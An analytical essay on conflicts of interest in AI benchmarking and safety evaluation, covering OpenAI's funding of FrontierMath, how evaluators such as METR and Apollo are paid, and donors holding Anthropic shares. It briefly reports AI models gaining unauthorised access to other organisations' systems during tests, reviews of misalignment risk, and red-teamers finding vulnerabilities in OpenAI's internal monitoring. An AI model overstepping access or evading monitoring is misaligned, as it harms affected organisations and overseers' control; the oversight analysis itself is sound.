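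The other safeguard was a holdout set of problems that Epoch would keep from OpenAI to check its scores. Besiroglu wrote about this set as if it already existed. But Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Secretly Funded Benchmarking Dataset Linked To o3 Model* quotes Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, as saying "we're currently developing a hold-out dataset". In its late-January statement, Epoch was still finalising the set of 50 problems. OpenAI would own these too and would see the questions but not the solutions. This protects less than withholding the questions as well, since a company can pay its own mathematicians to solve them.

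### What the mathematicians knew

The contributors had signed confidentiality agreements that covered only the problems. In a post summarised by The Decoder, the contractor estimated that most of them believed their work would stay private and that only Epoch would use it. Epoch AI concedes that "many contributors were unaware" of the arrangement.

The secrecy clause doesn't fully excuse this. Epoch said the contract allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but not which one. Besiroglu said Epoch had told some contributors this, but not systematically. He also said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them everything.

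The best-supported complaint about FrontierMath is that mathematicians lost the chance to decide whether to help an AI company improve its models. Some might have refused or asked for more money, though nobody has established how many. Losing that choice harmed them regardless of what OpenAI did with the problems.

Epoch defends the partnership by saying that a test of this size and quality is expensive, that it approached several possible funders before OpenAI, and that industry sponsors make a benchmark more useful to the field. It adds in a footnote that the technology investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. These are good reasons for taking OpenAI's money, but they don't explain why Epoch accepted the secrecy.

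### Whether o3 earned its score

OpenAI had run the December test itself, on problems it owned, and no outsider had checked the result, so it was reasonable to suspect that o3 had been trained on the answers. Meyer asked OpenAI whether it had used its access in training and had no reply by 21 January. Soon afterwards Nat McAleese, a researcher at the company, publicly denied that it had. He said OpenAI had downloaded FrontierMath long after finalizing o3's training data and had not used it to guide the model's development. Glazer thought the score was "legit" but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run a test on the holdout problems. He promised that this test would be "airtight".

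On 18 April 2025, Epoch published its own results for the version of o3 that OpenAI had just released, as Crouse reported in *OpenAI's o3* (2025). The model solved only about 10% of the problems, but there are several possible innocent explanations for the gap between this and OpenAI's own result. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used more computing power or better supporting software, or that the results may differ because OpenAI used an earlier set of 180 problems and Epoch a later set of 290.

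The choice of problems can't account for the whole gap. Ten percent of 290 is 29 problems, while 25% of 180 is 45. Even if all 29 came from the older set, the released o3 would have solved only 16% of that set. If it could also solve the ten problems that Epoch had since made public and left out of its test, the figure would rise to only 22%.

Computing power probably explains more of the gap. When OpenAI announced o3, its research chief, Mark Chen, said the model passed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", as quoted in Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while working on an answer. OpenAI also confirmed that the released o3 was not the model it had demonstrated in December, according to *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* by ARC Prize, which runs another benchmark. The smaller o3-mini showed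 a similar gap, scoring 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch's, according to a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*.

OpenAI had the solutions to most of the 290 problems in Epoch's April test, so it wasn't the airtight test that Glazer had promised. But that access makes the low score mildly reassuring, because the released o3 should have scored much higher than 10% if OpenAI had trained it on those solutions.

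Epoch AI has since compared how well OpenAI's models do on problems the company has solutions to and on problems it doesn't. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the results for GPT-5.4 Pro, a later model. Tiers 1–3 are the original benchmark, and Tier 4 is a harder extension that OpenAI also commissioned.

| Part of the benchmark | Problems tested | Solutions OpenAI has | Score where OpenAI has the solution | Score on the rest |
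|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 237 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 25% | 55% |

Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. The difference in the first row might raise suspicion, but the one in the second row runs in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* also reports no significant difference for earlier OpenAI models. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had never seen five of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved, even though such problems made up fewer than half of the test.

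These comparisons are good at detecting crude cheating, because a model that had memorised the solutions should solve nearly all of those 237 problems, not half of them. They are much worse at detecting subtler use of the benchmark, because with only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, a difference of less than about 15 percentage points could easily be chance. They also provide little evidence about the December model, because OpenAI released a different model.

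There is no good evidence that OpenAI cheated, although the December score remains unverified. A stronger objection is that comparing the 25% with the earlier 2% overstates how much better o3 was under equal conditions, because the 2% came from Epoch's preliminary tests and the 25% from OpenAI's own, which used a lot of computing power. The AI critic Gary Marcus told Fortune that the presentation was "manipulative and disgraceful" and designed to make OpenAI look closer to human-level AI than it was. Chen's remark about computing power counts against the charge of deliberate deception, but OpenAI's silence about its access to the problems is harder to defend.

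### Trust in benchmarks

Officials who want to know how fast AI is improving often have little to go on except benchmark scores. Few of them could check a FrontierMath problem themselves, so they have to trust whoever runs the test. In November and December 2024, anyone relying on FrontierMath scores would probably have wanted to know that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, but this had not been disclosed to them.

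It is unclear whether the episode made people trust benchmarks less. Critics were angry and some said they would trust Epoch less, but a few weeks of online comments can't show a lasting change, or that any policymaker relied on the score. The disclosure is now easy to find. Epoch's results pages name OpenAI as the funder and mention its exclusive access, and Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) repeats this beside its chart.

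FrontierMath also had more errors than Epoch AI first estimated. At launch, Epoch estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors, according to *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025). In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch released the corrected version in June, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

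As far as anyone has shown, these errors distorted FrontierMath scores more than OpenAI's funding did. They were probably harder to find because few outsiders could inspect the problems, but any private benchmark has this drawback, whoever funds it.

### What Epoch discloses now

After the dispute, Epoch promised to publish information about industry funding and data access, and to tell contributors about both before they start work. Its *Funders* page now lists three projects with OpenAI: the original benchmark, a "FrontierMath Data Audit" in 2026, and work the same year on a verifier for a newer benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems.

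The audit is probably connected to the review that found the errors, but Epoch lists only the audit's name and year. More detail would be useful because whoever decides which answers are correct affects the scores, and OpenAI's models are among those Epoch grades. Corrections apply to every company's models, which limits how far they could favour one company, but readers can't tell what OpenAI contributed to the audit.

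The terms for the newer benchmark are better. It consists of problems that no human has solved, each with a verifier, a program that checks whether a proposed solution works. Epoch named the pilot's funder, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, at the top of its launch announcement. Epoch alone owns the benchmark and will sell access to the verifiers to anyone, though OpenAI is the only buyer so far, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page. OpenAI may still gain an advantage from this access, but its competitors can buy the same access.

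Epoch works for those competitors too. Google DeepMind has commissioned evaluations, and Anthropic is on the list for a small benchmark pilot in 2024. Elon Musk's xAI paid for a test of its Grok 4 model and supplied computing credits. Epoch says it signed no confidentiality agreement with xAI and publishes all results. Having several rival clients gives Epoch less reason to flatter any one of them, but it does less to counter an interest they all share, such as making AI progress look impressive.

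Epoch's published work offers some evidence of independence. Epoch reported a score for o3 far below the one its funder, OpenAI, had announced. In a report funded by Google, Epoch gave Gemini 2.5 Deep Think a record score but also described invented citations and a wrong answer to a grade-school word problem. Neither case rules out influence elsewhere, but a sponsor with control over the text would probably have softened both findings.

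Epoch's clients also include the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia, the British government's technology department and the EU AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI Act. Epoch doesn't lobby or recommend policies, but it wants its research to inform governments. It says most of its money comes from grants and donations, above all from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, which gave $22.7 million in October 2026.

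Epoch's list includes donors only if they gave at least $70,000, and it may leave out contracts worth less than $30,000. It gives amounts for most grants but not for Epoch's work for companies, so readers can't work out how much of Epoch's income comes from the developers whose models it tests.

Epoch's diversified portfolio also includes AI and semiconductor shares. The reasoning is that if AI takes off, the shares will rise and Epoch will have more money when its work matters most. The hedge is sensible but creates a conflict of interest, because governments and investors rely on Epoch for impartial estimates of AI progress, and optimistic estimates could raise the value of its shares. There is no sign that the holdings have affected its research. Epoch discloses that it has them, but not which companies they are in or how much they are worth.

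## Who pays for outside safety testing and safety research

Epoch AI sells services to several of the companies whose models it grades. METR and Apollo Research both test models for dangerous behaviour. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems, takes no money from AI companies, while Apollo Research, best known for testing whether models deceive people, asks the companies to pay a market price.

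Officials rely on evaluators like these for an impartial view. In September 2026, METR's president testified to the US Senate about incidents with AI agents, according to METR's *Updates* page. METR also advises the EU AI Office. So any interest that inclines an evaluator for or against a developer creates a conflict of interest.

### Donations or fees

METR is funded by donations from foundations, pooled charitable funds and individuals, plus a small contract with the EU AI Office. It can't accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies or gifts that those employees direct. METR says independent funding has been crucial to its freedom to choose the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate. It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and, in its reports on companies, to disclose any that remain.

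However, METR does accept in-kind support. AI companies give it "significant free tokens" (the small units of text by which developers charge for model use), which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. If an evaluator would otherwise have spent $2 million on tokens, getting them free leaves it $2 million more for salaries, much as a cash gift would. METR's funding page doesn't give the tokens' value, so readers can't tell how large the support is.

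METR could probably afford to pay for its ordinary model use, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. If it did, it would depend on AI companies only for what it can't buy, such as access to unreleased models.

An evaluator that refuses company money still has interests of its own, and so do its donors. METR's rule covers people who work for frontier AI companies, but a donor can own shares in one without working there. Donors who fear AI might also prefer alarming findings, and METR itself would matter less if losing control of AI turned out to be a remote possibility. None of this shows that METR's findings are biased, but readers may not be able to see all of these interests. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sorts subjects including funding and relationships with AI companies into six levels of confidentiality.

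Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) is based on the view that evaluation should become a normal industry in which customers pay for work. It describes fair market pay as the general rule until the field reaches a state where other mechanisms may be promising. This has a practical advantage over METR's approach, because few evaluators could raise $71 million in donations, and charities don't have to pay to test a rich company's product if the company pays.

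Apollo refuses work if the fee depends on the result. It also refuses other grants and investments from organisations it tests or expects to test, so that a company can't use them to reward a favourable report. Staff take no part in evaluating a company if Apollo considers them to have a financial interest in it.

These rules deal better with conflicts over the current contract than with an evaluator's interest in winning the next one. Suppose an evaluator has four clients that each supply a quarter of its income. None of its fees depends on a result, but a client that dislikes a report can take its next model elsewhere, and the evaluator then has to find new work or cut staff. Recusal can't help, because everyone at the evaluator knows this and has an interest in keeping the client, including people who own no shares in it.

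A "fair market value" is also hard to establish when only a few organisations sell this kind of testing. An overpayment could have the same effect as the side grants that Apollo refuses. Publishing the fee for each evaluation would let outsiders judge whether it was too high.

Credit rating agencies show what can go wrong when the assessed party pays the assessor. Until about 1970, investors paid for bond ratings. The agencies then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, which could choose whichever agency offered the best grade. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to large numbers of mortgage securities that later failed. The fees don't fully explain those ratings, because poor models and a housing boom that misled almost everyone also contributed.

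Companies also pay the auditors who check their accounts, but under much stronger rules. US law requires listed companies to have an audit, though they can change auditors. It also bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and requires the lead partner to hand over to someone else after five years.

A company doesn't have to commission its own assessment. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* explains that under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work beyond ordinary financial audits, a regulator or another third party can commission it. BABL AI has an interest in promoting AI assurance, but this arrangement is useful because evaluators can earn fees without having the developer as their client.

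### Dependence on access

A developer can influence an evaluator without paying it, because the developer decides who sees its unreleased models and internal records. If an evaluator loses this access, its reports lose much of their value, its staff have less interesting work, and its donors may wonder what they are paying for. The possibility of losing access can influence the evaluator's staff even if the developer never threatens them.

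In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from the evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise and independence, and it takes independence to mean that they hold no equity in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially or operationally. But according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic supplies the six-person team with equipment and workspace, so this level of access evidently requires some operational dependence.

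Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared such teams to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't revoke. Gyges is right about METR's lack of authority, since it can't order Anthropic to do anything, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. METR hasn't always had even formal promises of access. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and said it did "not yet have such arrangements".

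METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. That standard seems reasonable for the individuals concerned, but it doesn't follow that the whole organisation should withdraw, since an evaluator can keep people with close ties off a particular assessment.

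It is unknown whether fear of losing access has changed any METR finding. There is some evidence that criticism doesn't automatically end access. In May 2026, METR published a review that found one of Anthropic's safety arguments inadequate, and Anthropic gave it much more access later that year. OpenAI also let a METR employee and a colleague from another research group spend three weeks trying to defeat its internal monitoring, and METR publicly reported that they had found new vulnerabilities. But these cases may not be representative, because outsiders might never hear about a developer that quietly stopped inviting an evaluator.

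Working with several developers makes an evaluator less dependent on any one of them, though there are so few frontier companies that losing even one would still hurt the evaluator. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside the companies. METR also wrote a private report for each company. According to METR, the companies decided which non-public evidence it could publish but had no editorial control over the public report.

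Only an outside obligation would remove the dependence altogether. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate access" for external evaluators, but what counts as appropriate is open to argument. Developers that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, also made a political pledge to work with external auditors or evaluators. The pledge doesn't protect any particular evaluator, however, so a developer can keep it and still replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one.

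### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that evaluate AI, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets "minimum operating conditions" for independent evaluations. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons, helped write AEF-1 and has explained how it follows the standard.

SecureBio's funding policy falls between METR's and Apollo's. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no funding for other assessments, and every public report states which arrangement applied. No payment may depend on the results, and no developer may have organisational or financial control over its work. SecureBio chooses the methods and writes its own conclusions. Developers see the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they may not remove a result because it makes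 the model look bad. If SecureBio leaves something out, it tells readers whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

Some of SecureBio's practices go further than the standard and would have prevented much of the trouble over FrontierMath. It keeps a holdout set that it shares with nobody and regularly checks whether models do worse on it than on its other tests. It doesn't give companies the solutions, even to the tests it runs for them. Companies see only summary scores, which makes it harder to tune a model to particular questions, and they must agree not to train on any part of the tests.

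AEF-1's rules about conflicts are weaker. Joe Bak-Coleman, who also led the two studies of industry influence on social media research, compares them with the rules of scientific journals in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). His most persuasive criticism is about employment. AEF-1's question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", so someone who left the company last month, or hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

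The gap has already mattered in METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic. One member of the team was discussing a job with the company, but METR still answered no to the question about simultaneous employment. To its credit, METR disclosed the talks, and Bak-Coleman takes the example from those disclosures. AEF-1 also contains a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which arguably covers such talks. But disclosure seems insufficient here, because someone who may soon receive a salary from Anthropic has a direct interest in pleasing it, and METR could have left the evaluation to someone else.

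Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but does not bar its competitors. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, would assess OpenAI's systems from inside OpenAI. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the work. Guidelines from two American heart associations are stricter, because they treat a panel member's tie to a competing manufacturer as relevant and bar that member from voting. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and minority investors often have little say. The tie would matter most if Goodfire assessed OpenAI harshly, because critics could then question Goodfire's motives.

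Bak-Coleman goes too far when he says that the AEF-1 standard gives an appearance of independence to evaluations that are "clearly captured". His examples show conflicts of interest and, in some cases, weak disclosure, but none shows an evaluator changing a finding to suit a company. He is right, however, that AEF-1 can't address the pressure on evaluators to protect their future access, because the evaluators who wrote it can't make a developer keep granting access.

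In a January 2026 paper with a more ambitious goal, Miles Brundage and colleagues at 27 other institutions define a frontier AI audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, combined with an evaluation of its practices against relevant standards. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* summarises their eight principles, which include independence, rigour, access to information and continuous monitoring. Requiring both independence and access matters because more of one tends to mean less of the other. Auditors without ties to developers have usually had to test models through the same public interface as any customer, without seeing training data or internal documents. Apollo Research is among the 27 institutions and would presumably gain business if companies had to hire auditors, so the evaluators have a stake in this proposal too.

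### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An evaluator's reports provide some evidence of whether it follows its policies. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026. In these reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

The October 2026 review concerned misalignment, the risk that a model acts on goals its developer didn't intend. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic had just raised its estimate of the resulting risk of catastrophic harm from very low to low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the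 report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or removed any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic made no redactions, and while it reviewed the text, METR changed wording and some points of method but none of its conclusions. They describe METR's review as relatively lightweight because it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which meant METR had to take the company's account of its own systems largely on trust.

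METR's other recent work on Anthropic includes *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May; *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report; and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

| Published in 2026 | What METR examined | What METR concluded |
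|---|---|---|
| May | Anthropic's argument that the risk from its models automating research was very low | The report did not adequately support its conclusion |
| October | Anthropic's argument that the risk from misalignment was low | Probably correct, but the report was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment |
| November | Anthropic's updated argument about automated research | The risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold |
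| November | How much faster Anthropic's models were improving | Probably about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 |

A single critical review shows that an evaluator was willing to publish that particular criticism. Suppose an evaluator with no fear of losing access would publish a deserved criticism 90% of the time, and a fearful one 50% of the time. Someone who started with even odds between the two should be about 64% confident after one such review that the evaluator is unafraid. Three reviews would raise this to about 85%, but only if they were independent. METR's reviews come from one organisation writing about one company, so they should count for less than three independent reviews.

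In October METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion but objected to the argument for it. Such criticism is embarrassing for a developer but doesn't stop it from releasing a model, and it can even make the overall agreement more credible. METR would face a much harder test if it believed that the risk was high and that Anthropic should stop, and its record can't show what it would do then. Readers also can't see any criticisms that METR considered and left out.

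Outside review also appears to have changed what the public learns. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests. Anthropic had disclosed three of them in July, but its first search had missed some relevant records. It came across those records in August while collecting material for METR, and found the fourth case in them.

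The November assessment revealed that Anthropic's public statements differed from its private view. In its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the company might plausibly have exceeded that. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was more reassuring than the private version, though not false.

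METR placed the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks to estimate how fast the company was improving its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment but used free tokens, mostly to analyse the data. It estimated that the rate of improvement had about doubled, but wouldn't be surprised if the true rate were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

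Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that, under the October arrangement, Anthropic can no longer veto METR's publications. Anthropic can still require redactions of non-public information, and in November it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster.

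Anthropic left the October review intact, although it could have blocked it, and cut much more from the November assessment, over which it had fewer rights. The most likely explanation is that METR had seen far more confidential material by then. More access gives an evaluator a better basis for its conclusions, but readers can check less of the reasoning. METR did keep the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, which helps readers judge how much they are taking on trust.

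### Company money for safety research

AI companies also pay outside scientists to study how to make AI safer. These grants don't usually require scientists to judge the sponsor's product, so they put less pressure on any one scientist. The main concern is who chooses the projects, because in Holman and Bruner's model a company can bias a field just by choosing which honest scientists to fund.

OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants gave the sponsor the most control, because OpenAI set the priorities and selected the recipients. The programme began in December 2023 with $10 million, partly from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. It offered academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers grants of $100,000 to $2 million for work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Five months later, OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, which had given the programme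 its name. The grants could still pay for good research, but researchers can't base long-term plans on money that depends on one company's priorities.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded that summer. With philanthropic partners, they committed more than $10 million, mainly for new ways to test models for dangerous capabilities. At first a separate nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, administered the fund, with advice from a committee that included company and independent experts. The Forum later took over administering it. No single company could direct the money, but the four had a common interest in which dangers researchers learned to measure and which they neglected.

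In the UK, the government's AI Security Institute chooses the projects for its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. The project began in July 2025 with £15 million and backers that included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business. By February 2026 it had £27 million, of which OpenAI had promised £5.6 million, about a fifth. OpenAI said its contribution gave it no influence over which projects were chosen. Of the three arrangements, this one does most to separate company funding from the choice of research.

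This arrangement creates a different conflict, though, because the AI Security Institute also tests frontier models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and the public expects it to judge them impartially. The risk is small because the companies' contributions pay for outside research, not the institute's own testing, and a government has other sources of money. But officials would have an awkward choice if a large contributor hinted that a harsh test result might affect its next contribution.

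Freedom to publish matters in all of these programmes. University researchers, unlike most company scientists, can usually publish without asking permission. A grant agreement that let the sponsor block or delay a paper would remove that advantage, even if someone other than the sponsor had chosen the project fairly.

### The proposal for a pooled fund

Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a similar arrangement for testing. Frontier AI companies would pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, and the fund would pay evaluators instead of the developer whose model they assess doing so. The Frontier Model Forum would convene its founding members to provide the initial money. According to the article, philanthropy has sustained outside testing so far but is too unpredictable and too small to support a whole field.

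The best evidence for having someone other than the audited company choose and pay the auditor comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested an alternative with 473 factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). About half of the factories got randomly assigned auditors, who were paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated some of these auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors also earned more for accurate reports. They were 80% less likely than auditors chosen and paid by factories to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

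The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much a central pool would achieve alone. The random assignments and repeat measurements may have mattered more. Both are harder to arrange in AI because few organisations have the expertise to assess a frontier model, and a second team may not get the access it needs to repeat the first team's work. Experts can also reasonably disagree about the chance that an AI system will cause a catastrophe, whereas a smokestack reading has a correct value.

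Who controls the fund also matters. If the companies' industry body ran it, evaluators would need to please the developers as a group instead of a single developer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes outside assessment as something for member companies to use "where appropriate", to confirm their claims or add expertise. A fund built on that view might pay for many careful tests but few of whether a company should release a model at all. An independent board with a budget guaranteed for several years would reduce this risk.

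The board would also need a rule for choosing evaluators. Rewarding past output could entrench the companies' earlier choices, because the organisations with the most reports are the ones that developers have already given access. The public funder in Holman and Bruner's model made the bias worse in a similar way, by rewarding productive scientists. METR, which refuses company money, might also refuse a share of company money distributed through a pool.

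If payments were voluntary, a developer outside the Forum could pay nothing and still benefit from public trust in AI testing, and members could stop paying after a bad year or a critical report. A compulsory levy that a public body collected and spent would solve both problems, but it would need a law, and the companies would probably lobby over the rate and who ran it. Even with a levy, the fund could pay an evaluator to test a model but couldn't make the developer hand it over.

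## Safety nonprofits funded by people who own shares in AI companies

An evaluator that refuses all company money can still depend on a company's success, because some of the people who give to AI safety groups own shares in the companies those groups study. Suppose a donor, Ms Okafor, owns $100 million of shares in an AI company and gives a think tank $2 million a year. The company gives the think tank nothing and may not know it exists. The think tank is about to advise lawmakers on whether developers should pay for damage their models cause. If such a law cut the company's value by 10%, Okafor would lose $10 million, five times her annual gift.

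If officials rely on the think tank for an impartial assessment, its wish to keep Okafor's gift is a conflict of interest. If it instead campaigns openly against the law, the gift at most makes its work motivated advocacy, which means arguing for a position that also serves its own interests.

Promising the shares to charity doesn't remove the problem. Her charities, rather than Okafor, would gain from a higher share price. A think tank expecting $5 million of her shares would lose $500,000 if its advice led to the law and the price fell by 10%. It could sell the shares on the day they arrived, but until then it would have much the same stake as any other shareholder.

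### The main donors and their ties to Anthropic

Most of the known ties involve Anthropic and the effective altruism movement, which urges people to give where their money does the most measurable good. Its followers took an early interest in the risks of advanced AI. The largest funder of work on those risks is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a way to manage the fortunes of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*.

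Moskovitz's wealth comes mainly from Facebook, but he also invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. He has reportedly since moved his Anthropic shares into a nonprofit. If so, a higher share price would increase the amount he can donate but not his personal wealth. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, led the same round. He is also the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports many groups that work on extinction risks.

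Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), has a more personal tie to Anthropic. He works there, is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and led the work on the version of its safety policy announced in February 2026. He no longer runs Coefficient, and these ties give him no say in its grants, but staff who judge whether a group is too hard or too soft on Anthropic are judging how it treats their co-founder's employer.

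Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes many looser ties. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and at least two colleagues have publicly pledged to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. The Amodeis have distanced themselves from effective altruism, and attending a conference doesn't commit anyone to funding anything. These ties mainly show that donors, grantmakers and recipients often know one another and share assumptions about AI.

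Transformer also has a stake in the subject. It discloses in the article that its main funder is Coefficient Giving and that its publisher has received gifts from two other people or organisations the article mentions.

### How much money could arrive

Anthropic's seven co-founders have all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer values these pledges at a total of $37.8 billion, based on Forbes's estimate that each founder owned about 1.8% of the company and the $380 billion valuation from Anthropic's February 2026 funding round. On those figures, each pledge is worth about $5.47 billion, which Transformer rounds down to $5.4 billion before multiplying by seven. Without the rounding, the total is $38.3 billion.

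The same calculation works for any valuation *V*:

7 × 0.018 × 0.8 × *V* ≈ 0.10 × *V*

The pledges are therefore worth about a tenth of the company's value. If a stock market listing valued Anthropic at $1 trillion, they would be worth about $101 billion. The founders would probably own smaller shares by then, because issuing new stock dilutes existing owners. If Anthropic increased its number of shares by 10%, each founder's 1.8% would fall to about 1.64%, and the pledges would be worth about $92 billion.

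Even a small part of this money could transform AI safety. Transformer's comparison implies that Coefficient has given away roughly $4 billion across all causes in its history. A tenth of the $37.8 billion would nearly match that.

But much of the money may go elsewhere or arrive late. Donors who follow the movement's advice may fund malaria nets rather than AI research. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly at first, partly because they are busy. He expects Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually. The 10% pledge that several employees have signed isn't legally binding.

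Safety groups also remember the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, promised them large grants before the company collapsed in 2022. Some recipients then faced demands to return the money. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a project at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, points out that gifts from legitimately earned Anthropic shares wouldn't carry the risk of such demands, even if the AI industry crashed.

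Some of this wealth became available to spend in February 2026, when Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, the first such opportunity it had given them. Expected donations can also change what donors do before the money arrives. Kaufman had begun discussing the expected increase in donations two months before the sale. He reasoned that if other people were about to give his preferred charities much more money, his own donations would do more good if he gave first.

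### The selection argument

Critics worry most about which groups will get the money. They argue that Anthropic's employees mostly think the company is good for the world, so they will give to groups whose work fits that view, such as researchers who make models behave better and evaluators whose tests feed into the company's safety policy. They expect groups that want Anthropic stopped, such as PauseAI, to get little. This could happen without any donor threatening anyone or asking for a favour. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, a drug company biased its field in the same way, by choosing whom to fund.

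The critics could be right even if every group's budget grows. Suppose AI safety groups receive $200 million a year, of which $20 million goes to those that want to halt the building of more powerful models. New donors then add $800 million and give those groups $8 million of it. Their budget rises by 40%, to $28 million, but their share of the field's money falls from 10% to 2.8%. An official looking for witnesses or published reports will then find far more from groups that accept continued development.

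Some evidence supports parts of this argument. Karnofsky has argued for approaches that help AI companies do more "risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". A donor who agrees would have little reason to fund a campaign for a pause. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, accuses Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

Elmore's accusation is weak evidence about Coefficient's motives. She leads PauseAI US, which wants the money, and Coefficient may think that her campaign doesn't work. Either financial interest or sincere disagreement would lead Coefficient to refuse funding, so its motive can't be inferred from the refusal.

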